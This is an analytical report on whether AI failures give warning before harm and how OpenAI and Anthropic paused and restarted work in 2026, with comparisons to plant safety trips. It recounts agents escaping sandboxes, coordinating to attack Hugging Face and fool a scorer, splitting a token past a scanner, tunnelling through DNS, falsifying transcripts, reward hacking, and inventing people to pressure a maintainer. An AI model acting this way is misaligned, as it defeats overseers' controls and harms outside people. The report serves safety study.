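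A third objection is that formal verification does not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can verify a whole system without verifying every part. They cannot formally define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise every object correctly, for example, but they can define a collision. This reply is convincing for cars and reactors, but for a chatbot the system includes the people who read its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for every plausible human response instead of predicting one. The timing condition is then almost impossible to satisfy, since one plausible response is to act on bad advice immediately.

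Khlaaf's objection about general-purpose models is harder to answer. Safety engineers assess a system for stated conditions of use, but a model that anyone can use for anything has no such conditions, and therefore no normal range. She proposes defining an operational design domain, which describes where and how the system should work. A self-driving car, for example, might be approved for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets. Developers could write graded limits for each domain, and a monitor could detect when the system leaves it. Developers would have to give up some of the generality that makes these models valuable, or accept that the limits cover only some uses.

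Critics may also say that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The second argument is weak because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a verifier has to account for every route.

AI systems may also evade limits. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that tracks harm in normal conditions can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, and note that most approaches to AI safety share this problem. A developer can reduce it by never rewarding a model for staying inside a warning limit, so that training does not teach the model to hide. The model could still work out the limit by itself.

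Finally, stopping every bad action may not produce a good result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which AI agents carried out transactions for users, and intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving money between accounts, the money could end up in neither. A trip for an AI agent therefore needs a defined safe state, such as one with the unfinished transaction reversed. The review also finds that runtime monitoring, the only approach with demonstrated use in real products, gives guarantees for just one step or a short sequence. If a developer needs 30 minutes to notice a problem, a guarantee that covers the next few seconds does not satisfy the timing condition.

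## Whether AI failures give warning before harm

The timing condition is one of three things that a warning margin needs:

- a variable that someone can measure and that changes before the harm
- a path to harm that passes through the warning zone instead of jumping over it
- a crossing time longer than the time needed to detect the change and respond

Process plants have had accidents of three kinds. At Buncefield a gauge stuck, at Anacortes equipment ruptured while inside its design limits, and at T2 a runaway reaction was too fast for the relief device.

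Whether an AI failure gives warning before it causes harm can depend on the time scale. Abilities grow over months as developers release new models, habits form over weeks of training, and a single agent can cause harm within hours. Good warning on one of these scales does not guarantee any warning on the others.

### Abilities that improved by degrees

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

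Models had been getting closer to finishing the attack, as their partial scores showed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, every model before April would have scored zero. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones, and they could set an alert at any of them.

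However, Opus 4.6 came out in February, so its score gave at most two months' warning. That may be enough time to restrict access to the next model, but not to repair the many weakly defended networks it could attack.

The scores also contain errors. Models got further when AISI let them process more text, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have improved beyond the maximum it allowed. This limit always makes the score too low, just as a thermometer reads low when it loses heat along its mounting, so evaluators should allow for the error in full. However, the simulated network had no defenders and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts, so the score is weak evidence of how they would perform against well-defended companies.

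AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete reliably, measured by how long human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If a developer sets an alert at a quarter of the task length it considers critical, the length must double twice to get from the alert to the critical length. That leaves a margin of 16 months at the first rate and about nine at the second.

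Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial control equipment, that no earlier model had finished. Developers who test only at each new release could miss an improvement like this.

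Whether such improvements count as jumps depends partly on which models one includes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says today's cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend. In a November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Discussing this report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, and that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. If he is right, a developer can see the warning well before governments and the public do.

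### Sudden changes

In 2022 Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. For example, an evaluator might accept a model's ten-digit number only if every digit is right.

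| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70%, but the evaluator sees almost no improvement. Counting correct digits would reveal the progress, as counting steps did in AISI's simulation.

Partial scores do not remove every sudden jump in measured ability. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities appear only once a model's training error falls below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. Partial scoring also requires evaluators to know the steps in advance, which they may not for a new kind of harm. The harm itself can rise as steeply as the rate of completing the whole task, since a thief who completes 31 of 32 steps still has no data.

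Changes in a model's behaviour are harder to anticipate than changes in its capabilities. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on rewards that only approximated what the designers wanted. In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and received a reward for high average traffic speed. Agents with small neural networks merged normally. Agents with larger ones learned to stop on the slip road, because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Stopping raised the average speed but kept the car from joining the motorway.

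A designer who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement. These were small simulations, but they support the warning from Dalrymple and colleagues about measures that a system optimises against.

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. They trained another version to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain trigger. It also behaved badly on other subjects, but mostly when the trigger was present, so an evaluator who did not know the trigger would have found little wrong.

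Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found that the change could happen abruptly during training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later identified a pattern of internal activity that tracked the misalignment, and reversed the effect with a few hundred harmless training examples. Developers might use such a pattern as an early warning, since detecting it does not depend on asking the model the right question, but for a problem they had not yet seen, they would still have to know which pattern to watch.

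### When the gauge reaches the top of its range

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to METR's January 2026 description of the task set, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or longer.

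AISI had the same difficulty. Its set has six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits the amount of text a model may process partly because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a horizon. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much, and the level transmitter at Texas City had the same limitation.

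Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added tasks that would take people much longer and others that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, nonetheless say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Tasks that need human judges extend the range of capabilities that can be measured, but they probably take longer to score, which uses up some of the margin between warning and harm.

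Errors can be large even within the range. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower recent models' horizons by about 30%, and it could not rule out a reduction of up to 60%. AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons double about every 4.2 months, so a 60% reduction would move a model back about five and a half months on the trend.

Models can also distort the measurement by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as extracting hidden answers. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

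It is also unclear how well test scores transfer to real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show this length growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast. Results also differ between fields. In its January 2026 notes on the limitations of its time-horizon measure, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. An alert level set in one field may therefore be far too high or too low in another.

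A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test and real conversations. The best model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests will overstate its safety, and this error could grow as models improve.

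### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model must break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox intended to isolate it from the internet and other agents. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some problems may have had no solution.

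Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, cooperated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

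The first signs appeared two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 60 days |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices | 46 days |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 14 days |
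| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service; responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | 6–7 days |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations after closing the known routes | 4 days |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | 3 days |

In hindsight, the incident met all three conditions for a useful warning. OpenAI could observe unauthorised communication and internet access, both occurred before the attack, and OpenAI had weeks to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that some could have led to an earlier response.

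The response was the weak part. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. A written limit, such as stopping any run in which agents get around their isolation, would have applied on 26 May and 27 June without staff having to judge how serious each case seemed.

Such a limit might have caused many needless stops. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and it wants companies to log them systematically. Until they do, nobody can calculate how often a sign like the one on 27 June is not followed by harm.

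The early excursions may also have done lasting damage. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Its later review found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems became more frequent over a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. Closing the routes in early July therefore did not undo the effects of training on the model, just as cooling an overheated furnace tube does not restore the service life it has lost. Agents found a new route within about a day of the restart.

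This gradual rise is encouraging because a developer could set a limit on it during training. But OpenAI found the rise with a monitor it had improved after the incident, so this was also a favourable test.

The attack itself left much less time, because in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several. On 19 July, eight days after the attack began, OpenAI received the alert that led to its response. The agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems had triggered the alert, and OpenAI did not connect it to Hugging Face until 20 July. By then the attack had already wound down, because many agents' runs had ended on 12 July for reasons that the METR and Redwood investigators could not establish.

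Limits on each agent separately might not have been enough either. Agents with different tasks divided the work, shared their findings and sometimes risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Khlaaf pointed out in 2023 that methods designed for failures of individual parts overlook failures that emerge from the whole system. The number of agents in contact with one another would have been a better variable here. More than 50 had joined the new message board within hours of the first message, more than two days before the attack.

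### Ten test runs out of 122

A few days later AISI had an incident of its own, during a cyber exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in all between 25 and 28 July.

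| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. However, it judged that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, because stopping them depended on people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

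AISI had less warning than OpenAI. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had not seen a model target real people in this way before, and the other models' result of zero out of 44 would not have revealed the danger. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which left others little time to change their tests.

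AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Detection took up to three days because the monitoring that caught the traffic was general and not designed to watch the exercise. The agent's plan depended on a person approving its code, which slowed it down. An agent that didn't need approval could have finished long before the alert.

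Both incidents involved tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. A developer could therefore limit how long an agent works without progress and end the run safely at that limit. This would not catch every case, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

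### Warning by type of failure

The table sorts AI failures by how well the evidence so far meets the three conditions. The times are rough and come from only a few cases.

| Type of failure | What can be measured | Path to harm | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gains a dangerous ability | Partial progress on hard tests, until they saturate | Mostly gradual, with jumps between versions | Weeks to months |
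| Training teaches a model to cheat or evade controls | How often it does so during training | Gradual in OpenAI's run; abrupt in some experiments | Days to weeks |
| An agent escalates during a task | Access gained, contact with other agents, effort without progress | Several steps | Hours to days |
| An agent takes one harmful action | Possibly its written reasoning | One step | Seconds, or none |
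| A model has a hidden trigger | Possibly its internal activity | One step once the trigger appears | None |

Graded limits suit the first three kinds of failure. For a dangerous ability, the alert level has to be far enough below the critical level to allow for a jump between versions as well as the usual trend. For habits learned in training, the response should include correcting or discarding the model, because fixing only the systems around it is not enough. For failures that develop during a task, an automatic stop is more realistic than a human decision, because the later steps can finish before anyone has had time to investigate.

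A single harmful action, such as deleting a company's records or sending a dangerous instruction, gives no measurable warning. Developers have to prevent it by withholding the permission or requiring a person to approve the action. Plants also rely on prevention for hazards that develop too fast for a trip to stop, for example by keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. Hidden triggers are worse, because months of good behaviour are weak evidence that a model has none.

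A type of failure that gives warning now may later give less. Developers currently rely on written reasoning and transcripts for much of their view of what an agent is doing. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, looked for ways to falsify them. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of an action. All of these were small, obvious trials, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. An agent that could falsify its records well might go through the same steps unnoticed.

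## How AI developers stopped and restarted systems in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026 after models misbehaved or came close to a capability threshold. Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The main halts are below.

| Began | Company | Trigger | What stopped | Restart |
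|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI | A long-running model got around restrictions during internal use | Employees' access to it | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
| April | Anthropic | Flawed training tasks piled up faster than staff could fix them | Changes to its RL environments | After about a month |
| July | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | RL on models meant for release | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
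| July or August | Anthropic | Claude models broke into real systems during tests | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL | Mostly by 31 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Piece by piece, as each met them |
| 20 September | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | RL and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |
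| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra strayed outside its authorised scope in tests | Its planned October release | Still held back on 18 November |

The reason in the last row comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. In its November post, OpenAI says only that it held the model back to meet its safety standards.

### What set off the stops

Only the Astra restrictions of 7 August clearly followed from a limit the company had already published. OpenAI applied them 25 days before it confirmed that the model was Critical, because it could not rule that out. This gave the limit a margin, much as a trip setpoint allows for instrument error. The other stops began when someone noticed a problem and judged it serious enough to justify a stop.

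The long-running model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI had told it to post some results only on Slack, while the benchmark's own instructions called for a public upload. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and uploaded the results. In another task, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token in two to get past the scanner and rejoined the halves later. OpenAI paused access after several such incidents, but did not say how many incidents, or how severe, would have required a pause.

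After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote a rule that works more like a trip. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had advised that a suspicious run did not need to stop.

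An incident on 20 September tested the rule. A model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful. After failing to reach search engines directly, it found that the DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, forwarded queries to the outside, and it used this route to question a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the alert came promptly, but the automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

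If this alert was in the highest priority class, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. In that case, the automatic stop and the staff backing it up would both have failed on the same demand.

### What had to be true before a restart

In a plant, a trip normally latches until someone resets it, and a careful company decides beforehand what that person must check. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly worked out their conditions for restarting while their systems were stopped.

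Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. A process plant would record the potential consequences of such a command as well as the actual ones.

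This was a favourable test, like the replay of the Hugging Face activity. The monitor's pause was also a weak latch, because the user, who wanted the work finished, could reset the trip by inspecting the session and letting it continue.

OpenAI did not apply the lesson to the rest of the company in time. Its monitoring focused on internal use and the main training runs, and left out some other work with tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Anthropic had a similar gap. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its spring monitoring drive missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran.

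In August, OpenAI restarted its work one workload at a time, beginning with safety research. It required stronger isolation from the internet and more monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It held the largest RL run until the new requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports a test of the model's conduct, built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

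That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not state what score a model needed to pass. A good result for one version also did not guarantee a good result for the next, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. The September model reached the internet 23 days after the largest run restarted, through a route that the new requirements had evidently not closed.

For the October restart, OpenAI tested its defences harder by having teams of its own agents try to break out of the research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and improved its shutdown system, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder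 route that a persistent agent could find.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not specify which improvements would be enough. A plant manager could not tell from such a condition when a latched trip may be reset.

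OpenAI did not restart two models. It deactivated the unnamed model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026), and does not intend to resume training the one from September. Discarding a model also removes any unwanted behavior it learned in training.

In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, before it had learned this behavior, and changed the training environments. A developer that keeps earlier copies can undo this kind of damage if it notices early.

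### Certificates and exit criteria

Anthropic's freeze in April came closest to a plant's restart procedure. The company was producing RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, faster than it could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and wrote a specification for them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and required each repaired one to pass a new review before entering another training run.

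Human reviewers dismissed some of the automated flags as mistakes, much as plant operators may dismiss a real alarm after many false ones. As a result, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were, but written criteria leave a team less room to declare itself finished when a deadline approaches.

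After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also wrote conditions for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. Before an evaluation, they should verify that the sandbox has no internet access, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. During the evaluation, a monitor should end the exercise if the model goes beyond the stated scope. The checks beforehand resemble start permissives, but they depend on the evaluators following them, whereas a control system can block a pump from starting.

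By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better detector, so the company was lifting the stop part by part, according to hazard.

### Who checked

In their posts on the pauses, neither company named who ordered or ended them. Formally, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who want a model finished therefore also have the authority to let work on it continue. OSHA's rule does not specify who may order a startup either, but a plant's managers answer to an inspector who can demand the records.

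Outside reviewers looked mostly at what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face incident two days before the largest run restarted. In a separate pilot review, they found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pilot review's findings became public on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

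Anthropic resumed testing while its independent review by METR was still only planned, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

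Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A rule that requires a company to stop when a behaviour occurs offers little protection until the company can detect that behaviour.

### Changes to the written commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development among the elements that developers' policies shared. Anthropic had promised to pause the training of a powerful model if its capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that the company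 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the less careful developers get ahead and the world may end up no safer. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These may push the company to improve, but missing one does not stop a training run.

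By August the two companies' positions seemed to have reversed. OpenAI had slowed down, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its two statements are compatible because it never stopped work on a whole model, and "pause" can mean stopping either some training environments or all work on a model.

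In September OpenAI committed to respond, if necessary by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, which leaves the decision to its own judgement. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to its November post, the advisory group "may" review the conclusions of the safety reviews that a model must pass between stages.

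### Discretion or fixed criteria

The companies have good reasons to keep some discretion. OpenAI's existing evaluations did not detect the long-running model's failures, so a rule based on them would have cleared the model. Discretion also lets a company continue safe work while it repairs the rest. Pauses are also expensive. OpenAI reported great cost and delay from its August changes, and Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

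The expense is also the best argument for fixed criteria. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. Someone making that judgment while a costly run is waiting has many reasons to conclude that safety is keeping up. With a written limit, developers decide part of the question before they know which run it will interrupt.

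Anthropic's point about rivals applies mainly to long pauses. A developer that ends a single run because an agent has left its sandbox loses hours or days, and even OpenAI's broad stop in September lasted only 11 days. The point is therefore a weak argument against fixed rules for stopping individual runs, but a stronger one against promising to halt a whole model until its safeguards are developed.

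For those longer pauses, Anthropic wants a mechanism that is lawful, verifiable and common to the whole industry. Verification would need fixed criteria, because a competitor cannot check whether another company felt that its models were safe. Someone outside the companies would also need to control the criteria. Anthropic withdrew its pledge by publishing a new version of its own policy, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework while parts of its training were still on hold. In Britain, an offshore operator may not run a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case, so the company cannot relax the conditions on its own.
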